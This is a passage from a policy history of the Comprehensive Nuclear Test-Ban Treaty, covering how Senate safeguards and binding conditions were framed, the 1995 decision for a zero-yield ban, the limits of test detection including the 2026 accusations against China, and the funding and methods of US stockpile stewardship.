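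A president's letter commits the president who signs it politically but not legally, and fulfilling that commitment may depend on others. In his 1963 letter, Kennedy promised funds for underground testing "in confidence that the Congress will share and support" his policies. He died ten weeks after writing it, and Lyndon Johnson inherited his assurances as a matter of politics and good faith.

A declaration in the resolution of ratification is the Senate's own statement, so it remains on record when a president leaves office. But in 1990 the senators declared only what "should" happen, and a later Congress could decide otherwise, as the 1992 halt showed. People also forget which form a promise took. In 1990, Senator John Glenn described the 1963 safeguards as conditions the Senate had placed on ratification, but they had come from the Joint Chiefs and reached the Senate as testimony and a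 letter.

A binding condition in the resolution is the strongest of the four. On 12 October 1999 Joseph Biden, then a senator from Delaware, introduced an amendment that turned Clinton's safeguards into six conditions "binding upon the President". He argued that Clinton's safeguards were "merely statements of policy", which Clinton could not use to bind future presidents, but that conditions attached to the Senate's consent would bind them too (Congressional Record, 1999). He said that approving the conditions would "lock them in for all time". Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, had also asked for the safeguards to go into the resolution.

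Biden was right about presidents but overstated what the stewardship condition could do about funding. He told the Senate that it would "assure that the funding will be there", after complaining that the House had been reluctant to provide it. The condition names no sum, and a duty on the president does not oblige Congress to appropriate anything. When Senator Edward Kennedy raised the same worry, Biden gave a better answer. If Congress underfunded the programme and officials could no longer vouch for the warheads, the president would have to leave the treaty and test. Members who wanted to keep the treaty would therefore have a reason to fund the programme. Biden made this sound more automatic than it was, because the president had to withdraw only if he determined that testing was necessary.

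Making a safeguard permanent can also be a mistake. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs insisted on readiness to test in the atmosphere. In 1993 Congress decided that the country no longer needed this readiness and prohibited spending on it. If the Senate had made that safeguard a binding condition, presidents would still have been required to maintain a capability that Congress had forbidden them to fund. A condition of this kind needs a review date or a procedure for dropping it.

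A condition also depends on the treaty. The 1999 conditions never took effect, because the Senate rejected the resolution that contained them. An ordinary law can take effect even if the treaty fails. In his *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty With Documentation*, Clinton (1997) promised a domestic law requiring one part of his package, an annual assessment of whether the warheads were safe and reliable. The assessments continued after the treaty's defeat, and by 2009 the secretaries of defense and energy had given the president thirteen of them. Congress can repeal a law, but a safeguard that needs money depends on Congress every year anyway. It makes sense to put the funding promises in a statute and use binding conditions for what the president must do.

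Senators' statements in debate count for less than any of this, so a senator who cares about a point should get it into the resolution. When Bush ratified the Threshold treaties, he noted in his *Statement on the Ratification of Soviet Union-United States Nuclear Testing Limitation Agreements* (1990) that several senators had spoken about how to interpret treaties, and then said he preferred President Reagan's view.

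### Why vague promises pass

Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the opposition to the CTBT, said of Biden's amendment, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards," and the Senate adopted it without a vote. Hardly any senator opposes modern laboratories or good intelligence. Supporters of the treaty could read the list as a description of what the government was already doing and opponents could read it as a demand for much more, so both could agree to it without settling the difference.

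Five of the six safeguards that Clinton called "concrete, specific" set no date or quantity and named no official responsible for the result. Only the withdrawal safeguard specified who would advise whom, and about what.

The argument about what the promises meant came later. By 2009 the treaty's supporters could say the government had kept them. Congress had, on average, given the weapons programme slightly more than presidents requested, and had paid for the world's largest laser and a series of record-breaking computers. Opponents could reply that the defense secretary, Robert Gates, had warned of "a serious brain drain" among weapons designers. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore said tight budgets were eroding their work. One of the main types of seismometer in a network that helps detect nuclear tests had been out of production for ten years.

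Both sides may have had their facts right, even allowing for the directors' interest in larger budgets. Nobody had agreed beforehand on whether a new laser could make up for a retired designer. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly because the safeguards didn't specify how to carry them out, which left no way to measure progress.

Senators can write precise conditions when they want to. In 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on American test sites. It recommended that the president not complete ratification until he had certified that there were enough resources and time to prepare, including against spying. Anyone could check whether he had made that certification.

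### The proposals of 2009

The 2009 report suggested adding specific measures to each safeguard and proposed new safeguards for the plants that build warheads and for the nuclear forces. Since 1963 the lists of safeguards had covered other countries' entire nuclear programmes but only warhead research at home. The Chiefs had presumably seen no need for more, because the factories were then fairly new and running at full capacity. By 2009 one plant still relied on a steam system that had run continuously since 1954. In 2007 a bomber had flown between two Air Force bases with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were on board.

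| Revised safeguard | Who would carry it out | Some of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead research | Weapons laboratories | More postdoctoral fellowships; a warhead design competition every five years |
| Ability to resume testing | Laboratories and the Nevada test site | A yearly rehearsal with a dummy device; written conditions for resuming |
| Production plants (new) | The plants | Replacing outdated buildings; making small batches of warheads for practice |
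| Nuclear forces (new) | Defense Department | Designing new submarines; checking that units follow revised handling rules |
| Detecting explosions | Monitoring specialists | Training more seismologists; sharing unclassified advances with the CTBT's organisation |
| Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Research on satellite sensors; closed testimony on their own shortcomings |

The case for including the plants is fairly good. Engineers who cannot test a refurbished warhead want to copy the original closely, which requires working plants. Including the forces is harder to justify. A test ban does not make the Air Force take less care of its missiles, and a package that covers submarines and bombers starts to look like a general bill for nuclear weapons.

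For five of the six safeguards, the officials in charge would testify to Congress every year. For the sixth, intelligence, the report called for testimony in closed session but did not specify how often. In most cases, people "holding other perspectives" would appear beside the officials. This is sensible because a laboratory director who testifies alone is assessing his own work.

Hearings might not be enough. The measures would involve several agencies and much classified science, and according to the report, a congressional committee probably could not keep track of them all. The report suggested a permanent office to do so. It could sit inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in an outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences or JASON, a group of scientists who advise on defence. The auditors would be more independent of the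 weapons programme, but the scientists would be better able to tell when a laboratory was misleading them.

### What budgets and other numbers miss

A budget is the easiest thing to measure. Congress could promise a fixed sum every year, adjusted for inflation, and anyone could see whether it had paid. The Congressional Research Service gave several reasons for caution. The work changes as scientists solve old problems and find new ones. If a warhead developed an expensive fault, managers with a level budget would have to take the money from something else. Congress could pay for such surprises separately, but then it would again have to argue over the total every year. Above all, a budget doesn't show what the government got for its money.

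A safeguard that fixed spending on stockpile stewardship at the original estimate would have been out of date by October 1997. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998) records a hearing that month at which Senator Harry Reid of Nevada noted that Congress had just provided about $4.2 billion for the year, some $200 million more than the administration requested. The Energy Department and the laboratories had since decided that they needed $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Reid accepted their explanation that they were still learning what the programme required.

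Spending on other things can also be counted towards a safeguard. Glenn complained in 1990 that the government had included a medical programme for the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out some 66 tests, in the safeguard for maintaining readiness to test again.

Output targets are also hard to set. Congress could require the plants to be able to make 100 warheads a year, but whether that is too many or too few depends on how large an arsenal the country wants. Research has no natural finishing point, and scientists who must meet a short-term target may neglect slower work that matters more. It may be reasonable to adjust a target as circumstances change, but critics may say that such a flexible target is not a real one. Some of the best measures are yes-or-no questions rather than numbers, such as whether the directors testified this year or whether the laboratories held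 the design competition.

### Rewriting the laboratory safeguard

In the 1999 version, the United States promises modern facilities and programmes "designed to attract, retain, and ensure the continued application of human scientific resources". To make this checkable, a drafter first has to separate the goal from the means. The buildings and programmes are means. The goal is to have people who can judge a warhead without exploding it. The drafter then needs a responsible official, a test of success, a date and a consequence. The result might read as follows, with numbers that are only placeholders:

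> For each type of warhead in the active stockpile, the Secretary of Energy shall employ at least twelve scientists whom an independent panel has judged qualified to assess it, including four hired within the past ten years. Every five years the panel shall test them by asking them to find faults it has hidden in a simulated warhead. By 31 March each year the laboratory directors shall report the staffing numbers, the latest test results and any dissenting views to Congress. If the laboratories fall short, the Secretary shall send Congress a remedy and its cost within 90 days.

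Had a clause like this been in force, the count would have shown whether the brain drain Gates described was happening. The clause requires recent hires because a laboratory could otherwise meet its total with people about to retire. The panel sets the standard because managers who are short of staff would be tempted to lower it. The clause uses hidden faults instead of the design competition because new warhead designs could lose the treaty some of its supporters. The clause cannot make Congress provide the money, but it shows members the cost and makes a refusal public.

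The panel would need the power to change the numbers, since a smaller arsenal may need fewer people. It could answer the complaint about elastic targets by publishing its reasons and giving Congress six months to object before a change took effect.

Precise wording makes a safeguard politically harder to agree on. A senator who would have readily accepted "modern laboratories" may ask why the number is twelve rather than twenty, and a laboratory director will probably ask for thirty. But if they cannot agree on a number before the vote, they would not have agreed afterwards on whether the government had kept a vaguer promise.

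## Drawing the line between banned tests and permitted research

Clinton's first safeguard promised "effective and continuing experimental programs" under a treaty that would ban every nuclear explosion. The value of this promise depended on which experiments counted as explosions. American officials argued about this from 1992 to 1995. Their proposals for what the treaty should allow ranged from no nuclear explosions to blasts equal to 500 tons of TNT.

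### The fifteen tests of 1993

The 1992 law that stopped American nuclear testing for nine months then allowed up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996, and none after that unless another country tested. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in the debate and opposed further tests, describes the conditions. A safety test had to evaluate a specific new safety feature in an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security. Up to three of the 15 tests could be British, since Britain had no test site of its own.

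The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* still prohibits later tests, but a foreign test after September 1996 lifts the prohibition. India tested in May 1998, so on a plain reading the law has not barred an American test since.

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons, and she astonished her staff by declining to sign until she had learned more. The laboratories presented their plans to her and four outsiders: von Hippel, the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, the physicist Sidney Drell, and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert from Livermore.

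The plans fitted the law badly. The only new safety feature on the list was a chemical explosive less likely to go off in an accident. It was meant for warheads on submarine missiles, and the Navy had already refused it. The laboratories appeared to have no specific doubts about any warhead's reliability. They wanted some of the tests to fill gaps in their understanding of basic physics, a purpose the law did not recognise. Kidder and von Hippel told O'Leary that they were sceptical.

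Drell was thinking about the Senate and believed the government had to carry out the tests to win the laboratory directors' support for a treaty. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test and thought the United States might as well test too.

As von Hippel remembers it, the director of Sandia then told O'Leary that the laboratories could agree with her if she paid them as much for not testing as for testing. Stockpile stewardship grew out of that offer. O'Leary advised the White House that no tests were necessary. The secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed, but Clinton sided with her. On 3 July 1993 he announced that more tests might improve safety and reliability somewhat, but would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing.

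Von Hippel was on the winning side and wrote 26 years later, so his account may make the dialogue tidier than it was. Still, the United States held none of the 15 tests. The laboratories had asked for the maximum Congress allowed, so the limit on numbers did not restrain them. The law's stated purposes restrained them once an official with outside advisers compared each proposal with the law.

### From four pounds to 500 tons

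Negotiators in Geneva began work on the CTBT in 1994. The draft banned any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but did not specify the smallest explosion that counted. The five recognised nuclear powers tried to settle this by agreeing among themselves on a list of "activities not prohibited" that the conference chairman would read into the record.

Their positions were far apart. *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) reported them in April of that year. Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted the strictest possible ban. The table also includes the Pentagon's request from that summer. A ton in the table is 2,000 pounds.

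| Largest explosion allowed | Who wanted it | Multiple of the US position | What such a test could show, in general terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pounds | United States | 1 | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion; little about how well a weapon works |
| About 100 pounds | Britain | 25 | Much the same, with clearer measurements |
| 10 tons | Russia | 5,000 | Part of the early course of an explosion; most useful to a country new to nuclear weapons |
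| 100–200 tons | France | 50,000–100,000 | A partial check on a new, more advanced weapon |
| 500 tons | US Defense Department | 250,000 | Whether the first stage of a modern warhead starts as it should |

Russia's figure is uncertain. Clinton put it at ten tons in a letter to President Yeltsin, while one of his officials told reporters the same day that it was in the "tens of tons".

According to the Acronym Institute, China proposed banning any test that released nuclear energy because it feared that it lacked the technology for the tiny tests that the Americans and British favoured. Cochran and Paine add that if the treaty did allow small explosions, China reportedly wanted fairly large ones to make up for its weakness in computer modelling. Each government tended to call an experiment harmless if its own scientists were good at it.

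The Pentagon's requested yield, about 500 tons, was 250,000 times the American negotiating position but 1/300 of the 150-kiloton limit already in force and about 1/30 of the Hiroshima explosion. William Perry, the defense secretary, acknowledged in June 1995 that the government was considering tests of "several hundred tons". Carlin (1995) reported in *Clinton drops nuclear bombshell* that State Department officials strongly opposed them.

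The reason for the request was much narrower than the request itself. Robert Bell, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, explained it in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that stockpile stewardship would make tests unnecessary once it was fully running, in about ten years, but the Pentagon was worried about the years before then. If an important type of warhead developed a fault so serious that engineers had to rebuild the whole design, they would want to test the result at up to 500 tons. Nobody in the department proposed testing for any other reason.

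A treaty cannot easily give one country the right to test for its own contingencies, because every other member would have the same right and would decide for itself when it needed to use it.

### What the JASON scientists found

JASON, the defence advisory group, delivered a study of the question on 3 August 1995. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) had 14 authors, including eminent physicists such as Freeman Dyson and Richard Garwin, and warhead designers such as Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos. Drell, the chairman, had thought tests politically necessary two years earlier.

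They reviewed how the laboratories had tested and certified each type of warhead the country planned to keep, how far its expected performance exceeded the minimum it needed, and whether it showed signs of ageing. They then asked whether tests of less than a kiloton would add much to confidence in it.

They found the warheads safe and reliable, based on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years. Earlier warheads had needed nuclear tests to find or solve problems mostly because their design work was incomplete, which they believed the laboratories had since corrected.

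The study criticized the official American position. To keep a test's yield below four pounds, engineers would have to alter the device so drastically that the result would reveal little about the original, and the members had heard no persuasive case for such tests. Tests of up to 100 tons would give "a partial and possibly misleading performance indicator". Tests at 500 tons would provide important information, but only if the laboratories continued them indefinitely. A few years of tests would improve the scientists' theories and computer codes but would not confirm that warheads the plants rebuilt later would work. The members considered indefinite testing "tantamount to remaking a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty".

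This weakened the Pentagon's case but did not fully answer it. The Pentagon wanted to be able to test one rebuilt warhead in an emergency, and Drell and colleagues accepted that such a test would add some confidence. However, they thought a very serious fault might require a test of more than ten kilotons, at least 20 times the yield the Pentagon wanted. They advised the government to say it would leave the treaty if it needed such a test.

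The conclusions depended on the assumption that the United States would develop no new warheads. Anyone who wanted new ones would have put a higher value on testing. The members also said they had not studied in detail how to monitor a limit on very small tests, though they noted that it would require instruments at the test site.

Leo Florick, an Air Force officer who had worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, disagreed with the decision that followed and argued in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments* (1996) that the treaty should permit small tests. Most American weapons were designed to last 20 years, and their average age, then 13, would reach 20 in 2004. He also worried that some nuclear powers were less able than others to maintain their weapons without testing. The American warheads have long since passed the 20-year mark, and according to Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, the laboratories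 have reported year after year that they see no technical reason to test. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and firmly supports the treaty, but the laboratories had little reason to play down a need for tests.

### The decision for zero

On 11 August 1995, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" treaty. In *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, Clinton (1995) described his safeguards as "a central part of this decision". He also ordered the yearly assessment of the warheads that day.

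Clinton gave his reasons more frankly in his letter to Yeltsin, now declassified in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026). He argued that a treaty allowing ten-ton explosions would not be truly comprehensive. Other countries would call the treaty discriminatory and refuse to sign if only the five nuclear powers could carry out such explosions, and if everyone could, countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could use them to improve their weapons. Clinton conceded that other governments thought the American four-pound limit gave the United States an unfair advantage. He disagreed, but he was giving up that limit to get a treaty.

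The Pentagon did not get the 500-ton testing limit it wanted, but it did get the withdrawal pledge, which would allow "whatever testing might be required". Bell said this solved the same problem with less harm to the negotiations, because any country in Geneva could block agreement and a treaty allowing 500-ton tests had very little chance. He told reporters that all the national security agencies had recommended the decision. Cornwell (1995), in *US backs end to nuclear testing*, wrote that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Both accounts may be accurate if the Pentagon came to support the decision after seeing what it would get instead.

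This exchange is the most useful part of the story for anyone designing a package. An exemption in the treaty would have given all its members a right to test. The pledge covered the same danger, and larger tests as well, without giving other countries any right they did not already have. Its weakness was that leaving a treaty is a much bigger step than using an exemption in it. Cochran and Paine had reported Pentagon fears that a future president would hesitate to declare a faulty warhead a threat to the nation's supreme interests.

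The decision helped the negotiations in Geneva. France had said the day before that it would accept a zero-yield treaty once it had finished a last series of tests in the Pacific. By October American officials had drafted a joint statement in which Clinton and Yeltsin would support such a treaty. China's chief negotiator said in March 1996 that the treaty would prohibit test explosions "without any threshold".

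It helped Clinton less at home. On 4 August, a week before his announcement, the Senate had voted 56–44 to fund the kind of tests a zero-yield treaty would ban, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*. The foundation, a conservative research institute that opposed the ban, took this as evidence that the treaty would not get 67 votes. A funding vote is an imperfect guide to a treaty vote, but the treaty did fall short of 67.

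### What zero yield still allows

"Zero yield" is a slightly misleading name, because some permitted experiments release nuclear energy. When a plutonium atom splits, it gives off neutrons that can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of further splits each split causes. After *n* rounds, 1,000 initial splits become 1,000 × *kⁿ*. If *k* is 0.9, only about five are left in the fiftieth round, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, there are about 117,000, and the number is still rising.

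The American standard puts the line at *k* = 1. An experiment is legal if the material stays below that value (subcritical), even though some atoms split, and illegal if the material goes above it (supercritical), however little energy is released. This definition comes from statements by the negotiating governments, not from the treaty's text, and Kimball writes that all five recognised nuclear powers share it.

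A country that keeps to zero yield can therefore still carry out:

- subcritical experiments, in which scientists shock plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction;
- explosive tests in which another metal stands in for the plutonium, so that there is no chain reaction at all;
- laser fusion, in which powerful lasers compress a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until some of it fuses;
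- computer simulations of a nuclear explosion, which scientists check against the results of old tests.

Laboratories can learn a great deal about ageing warheads from permitted research. The main activity they lost, compared with what the earlier American position would have allowed, was the hydronuclear test, which slightly exceeds the treaty limit.

A line of this kind was needed because scientists who are allowed to conduct small nuclear tests for safety can hardly avoid learning things that are useful for weapon design. According to Cochran and Paine, Los Alamos carried out many hydronuclear experiments during the 1958–61 moratorium. Safety was one purpose, but at least one experiment appears to have helped develop a new battlefield warhead.

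### Why nobody can see the line from outside

Physicists at the test site can measure the neutrons to tell whether an experiment went supercritical, but seismologists in other countries have only ground motion to measure, and a test with a yield near zero produces hardly any. Preparations for permitted and banned experiments also look much the same. Kimball notes that the underground laboratory in Nevada where the United States conducts subcritical experiments could also host a hydronuclear test.

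The CTBT's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere, and often much smaller ones. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two Livermore experts who think the network could detect a few tons or less at known test sites, where scientists can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests. Even a few tons is thousands of times more than four pounds. Clinton admitted in 1995 that existing systems would not reliably detect very small tests.

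A tester can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. The most effective case on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock, the National Academies of Sciences expected a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion there might look like one of 8 to 15 tons, although the tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

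A higher legal limit would not have removed these difficulties. Under a four-pound treaty, inspectors would have had to show that a test released five pounds rather than three. Test sites would also have stayed open for nuclear tests, and outsiders would have struggled to tell preparations for a legal test from preparations for a larger one. Under the actual limit of zero, inspectors need only show that a supercritical reaction occurred to prove a violation. That proof is hard to get because the treaty provides for on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

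### The charges against Russia and China

The United States has long suspected Russia of secretly conducting very small nuclear tests. In March 2001 the press reported "a bitter division" among American intelligence agencies over whether Russia had been doing so for several years, as the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted. The State Department later took a firmer view, stating in a report on events in 2020 that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield" and did not meet the American zero-yield standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia denies the allegation.

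The department was more careful about China. It raised "concerns" about Chinese activity in 2020 but, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out, did not conclude that China had tested.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said that one test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave a time for the alleged 2020 test and a magnitude of 2.75.

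China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. DiNanno had in fact raised the charge while explaining President Trump's October 2025 order to test "on an equal basis". China's Foreign Ministry (2026) also cited an early statement by Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The statement was weak support for China's denial, because a small or muffled test might well leave no clear trace.

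Floyd said on 17 February that the network had recorded two very small events on the day of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tons, but that the data were not enough to determine their cause. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site, at the time Yeaw gave. Both explosions and earthquakes can produce the signal's features, and the two are especially hard to tell apart when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. An American think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, studied satellite images and found nothing conclusive either way, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

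China could have had a motive to test, because it has more to learn from new tests than the United States does. It carried out only 45 before it stopped in 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. How much it could learn depends on a test's yield. The National Academies judged that tests of 100 tons to a kiloton could help a country improve its designs, but that a test barely large enough to be banned would be of limited use. Nobody has published a reliable yield for the event of June 2020, if it was a test.

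American intelligence may have better evidence than it has released. The Polish Institute of International Affairs noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that members of Congress with access to the secret assessments had not disputed them, and took this as a sign that the agencies were confident. It also reported that no other government had confirmed the charge. On the public evidence, a Chinese test is possible but unproven. The Joint Chiefs had warned in July 1963 that the government would need evidence it could show to the world, and in 2026 it did not have enough.

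The dispute could still weaken the ban. According to RFE/RL, Yeaw said the United States would not keep to strict zero yield if others did not. A government that takes this position can resume small tests based on an accusation that nobody outside its intelligence agencies can check.

The United States has meanwhile tried to improve its detectors. The NNSA (2026), which runs the American weapons programme, reports that researchers set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test. They recorded the blast with seismometers, electromagnetic sensors and low-frequency sound detectors, and sampled tracers they had released with it. The experiment is part of the monitoring safeguard, and the treaty permits it because the explosion was not nuclear. The results should help interpret future signals, but they cannot add recordings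 of what happened in 2020.

Instruments at the test sites would do more to verify compliance. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Kimball proposes permanent neutron counters to monitor experiments near the line between permitted and banned, and extra seismic stations close to the old test sites to detect larger explosions. JASON said in 1995 that such measurements could be made without revealing weapon design secrets. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France called for talks that would include better ways to detect tests "of any yield". According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, a Chinese official had already said in April that his country had "no interest" in the strategic talks Washington was proposing,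 and Russia later rejected them too.

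## Giving the laboratories a programme in place of tests

Stockpile stewardship was the largest concession the United States made for the CTBT. In 1993, after the director of Sandia offered to give up tests in return for equal funding, Congress set up a programme to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law therefore made keeping the experts a purpose of the programme, which matters for the later argument over why the government paid for it.

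### How engineers check a warhead they cannot explode

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a plutonium core (the pit) until a chain reaction starts. The energy from the primary then sets off the second stage, called the secondary. If the primary fails, there is no nuclear explosion, and if it is too weak, the secondary will not perform as it should. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994), a JASON review that the Energy Department requested as the programme began, therefore discusses the primary at length.

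Every year engineers withdraw a sample of warheads from the stockpile and take them apart to look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of ageing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) compares an old warhead to a car left in the sun for years, with its glue peeling and its dashboard cracking. By 2000 the inspections had found no major problem, but had led engineers to modify some weapons.

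Sampling is more likely to find a fault over several years than in one. Suppose a fault affects one in ten warheads of some type. Engineers who open ten at random have about a 35 percent chance of missing it (0.9¹⁰). If they open ten more in each of the next two years, that chance falls to about 4 percent. This assumes that they recognise the fault when they see it, which may be harder. A fault shared by warheads of one type has also become more serious, because the number of main types in the stockpile fell from 24 at the height of the Cold War to seven by 2000.

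When engineers find a fault, they must decide whether it matters. In a few cases before 1992, they exploded a repaired warhead to check that the repair worked. Now scientists study each part of the explosion separately and combine the results in a computer simulation.

| Facility | What scientists do there | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| DARHT, Los Alamos | X-ray a mock primary from two directions as explosives crush it | How the shape of the collapsing core changes over time |
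| National Ignition Facility, Livermore | Fire lasers at tiny targets, including pellets of fusion fuel | How materials behave in conditions close to those in a secondary |
| LANSCE, Los Alamos | Pass neutrons through weapon materials | How explosives burn and age (neutrons show light elements better than x-rays do) |
| ATLAS, proposed in 1994 | Crush larger samples with pulses of electricity | What cracks and corrosion do to an implosion |
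| Underground laboratory, Nevada | Carry out subcritical experiments | How plutonium itself responds to a shock |
| Supercomputers | Simulate the whole explosion | Whether a fault would change the yield |

None of these facilities reproduces a whole nuclear explosion. The mock primary at DARHT uses another metal in place of plutonium, so it cannot show how plutonium behaves at the highest temperatures and pressures. It also cannot show "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel strengthens the primary. The Nevada experiments use plutonium but stay subcritical. By August 2025 the United States had conducted 34 of these experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service, and officials planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

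The simulations have to cover what the experiments leave out. Scientists check them against records of more than 1,000 past tests, and gain confidence when a simulation explains an old result that had puzzled them. But the old tests reveal less about a warhead that has aged or changed beyond any the laboratories tested. One Los Alamos scientist told the magazine that working without tests since 1992 was like walking an obstacle course in the dark after a last flash of lightning.

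If a fault is serious, the plants replace the part or refurbish every warhead of that type. The three laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces each assess the stockpile every year, and the secretaries of energy and defense pass these assessments to the president and Congress. Officials need not wait for the yearly report if an urgent problem seems to require a test.

### Rebuilding the W76

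The W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, shows how a refurbishment works. It entered service in 1978 and by 2009 was the most numerous warhead in the stockpile. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group overseeing its refurbishment, said in a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service that the engineers kept the nuclear parts as close to the original as possible, because small differences could have large effects on performance. Where they did not fully understand how the plants had made something, he said, they repeated the old process as exactly as they could.

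This was difficult for a material called Fogbank. The plants had stopped making it and lost the process, and Hannah's group worked hard to restore the process. The engineers also made improvements, including a better system for supplying the boost gas. These gave the warhead more margin, so it would still work properly if ageing or a new part weakened it slightly.

The Navy could have waited for the first of the proposed Reliable Replacement Warheads, which was a new design. Hannah also chaired the group for that project, so he had no obvious reason to favour the refurbishment. His group doubted that the plants could produce enough new pits in time. If the new design had failed, production of the refurbished warhead would already have ended years earlier.

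The Fogbank episode is awkward for both sides of the argument over stewardship. Engineers could not copy a material that nobody knew how to make, which weakens the critics' claim that worn parts could simply be replaced with copies. But the engineers lacked a manufacturing process, and the programme's lasers and supercomputers were not built to preserve one.

### What Congress paid

The Weapons Activities budget, which funds this work, fell to $3.2 billion in fiscal 1995, its lowest since the Cold War, according to *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (Mello, Lichterman and Weida, 1999). For fiscal 2000 the Energy Department requested $4.53 billion. The Cold War average for roughly comparable work was about $4 billion in 1999 dollars, so the laboratories and plants were at least as well funded without testing as they had been with it.

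From fiscal 1996 to 2008 Congress provided $68.9 billion, or about $5.3 billion a year. The appropriation grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, faster than inflation, and averaged 1.9 percent more than presidents requested.

By these measures Congress more than kept its side of the bargain. But a president's request is an imperfect measure of need, because officials usually trim it before Congress sees it. The laboratories also had some alarming moments that the average doesn't show. The House tried to cut $600 million from the programme for fiscal 2000, which badly shook the directors. They had predicted that the programme would fail without steady funding.

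In April 2026 Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, asked Congress for $27.4 billion for Weapons Activities (Williams 2026). That is about six times the request for fiscal 2000, before allowing for inflation, but not all of it is the cost of giving up tests. Williams told the House Armed Services Committee that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. The NNSA requested much less for research, $4.2 billion for fiscal 2026, which was $1.1 billion more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service.

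### Was it a payoff?

Mello and colleagues called stewardship a "political payoff" to the laboratories. They argued that the laboratories had little to do once testing ended and had helped to defeat earlier attempts at a comprehensive ban, so the government bought their acquiescence "behind closed doors" with a ten-year promise of $4.5 billion a year. One insider said that "by themselves the labs could not pull the train." The department also needed support from members of Congress whose states had production plants, so the plants soon joined the programme.

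Some of the treaty's supporters seem to have accepted the programme on these terms. A Democratic Senate aide said the National Ignition Facility deserved no money, but that the aide's senator was "not going to get in the way of the CTBT."

Critics also found evidence in the wording of the 1994 JASON review. It said the plan's "basic principle" was "to compensate for the termination of the underground testing program" with better instruments and computers, but later warned that the programme must not look like "compensation" that improved America's ability to design advanced weapons. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, thought the reviewers had contradicted themselves.

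This reading is strained. In the first passage, scientists compensate for lost information in the sense of adjusting to it, and the passage does not mention paying anyone. In the second, the reviewers worried that countries without nuclear weapons would think the United States was replacing tests with something just as useful for developing weapons. Von Hippel's recollection of what the Sandia director told O'Leary is much better evidence of a bargain than anything in the review.

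Greg Mello made a stronger argument about what the department had asked JASON to do. The department asked whether the proposed facilities would advance science, maintain skills and support confidence in the warheads, but not which of them were necessary or whether a smaller programme would do. Almost any large laboratory could meet those criteria. Mello also noted that Drell, who chaired the review, worked at a Stanford accelerator centre that received some $180 million a year from the department.

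The reviewers opposed hydronuclear tests, however, and wanted more experience with DARHT before judging whether a $400 million successor was worthwhile. They also advised deferring a decision on a large electrical facility called JUPITER.

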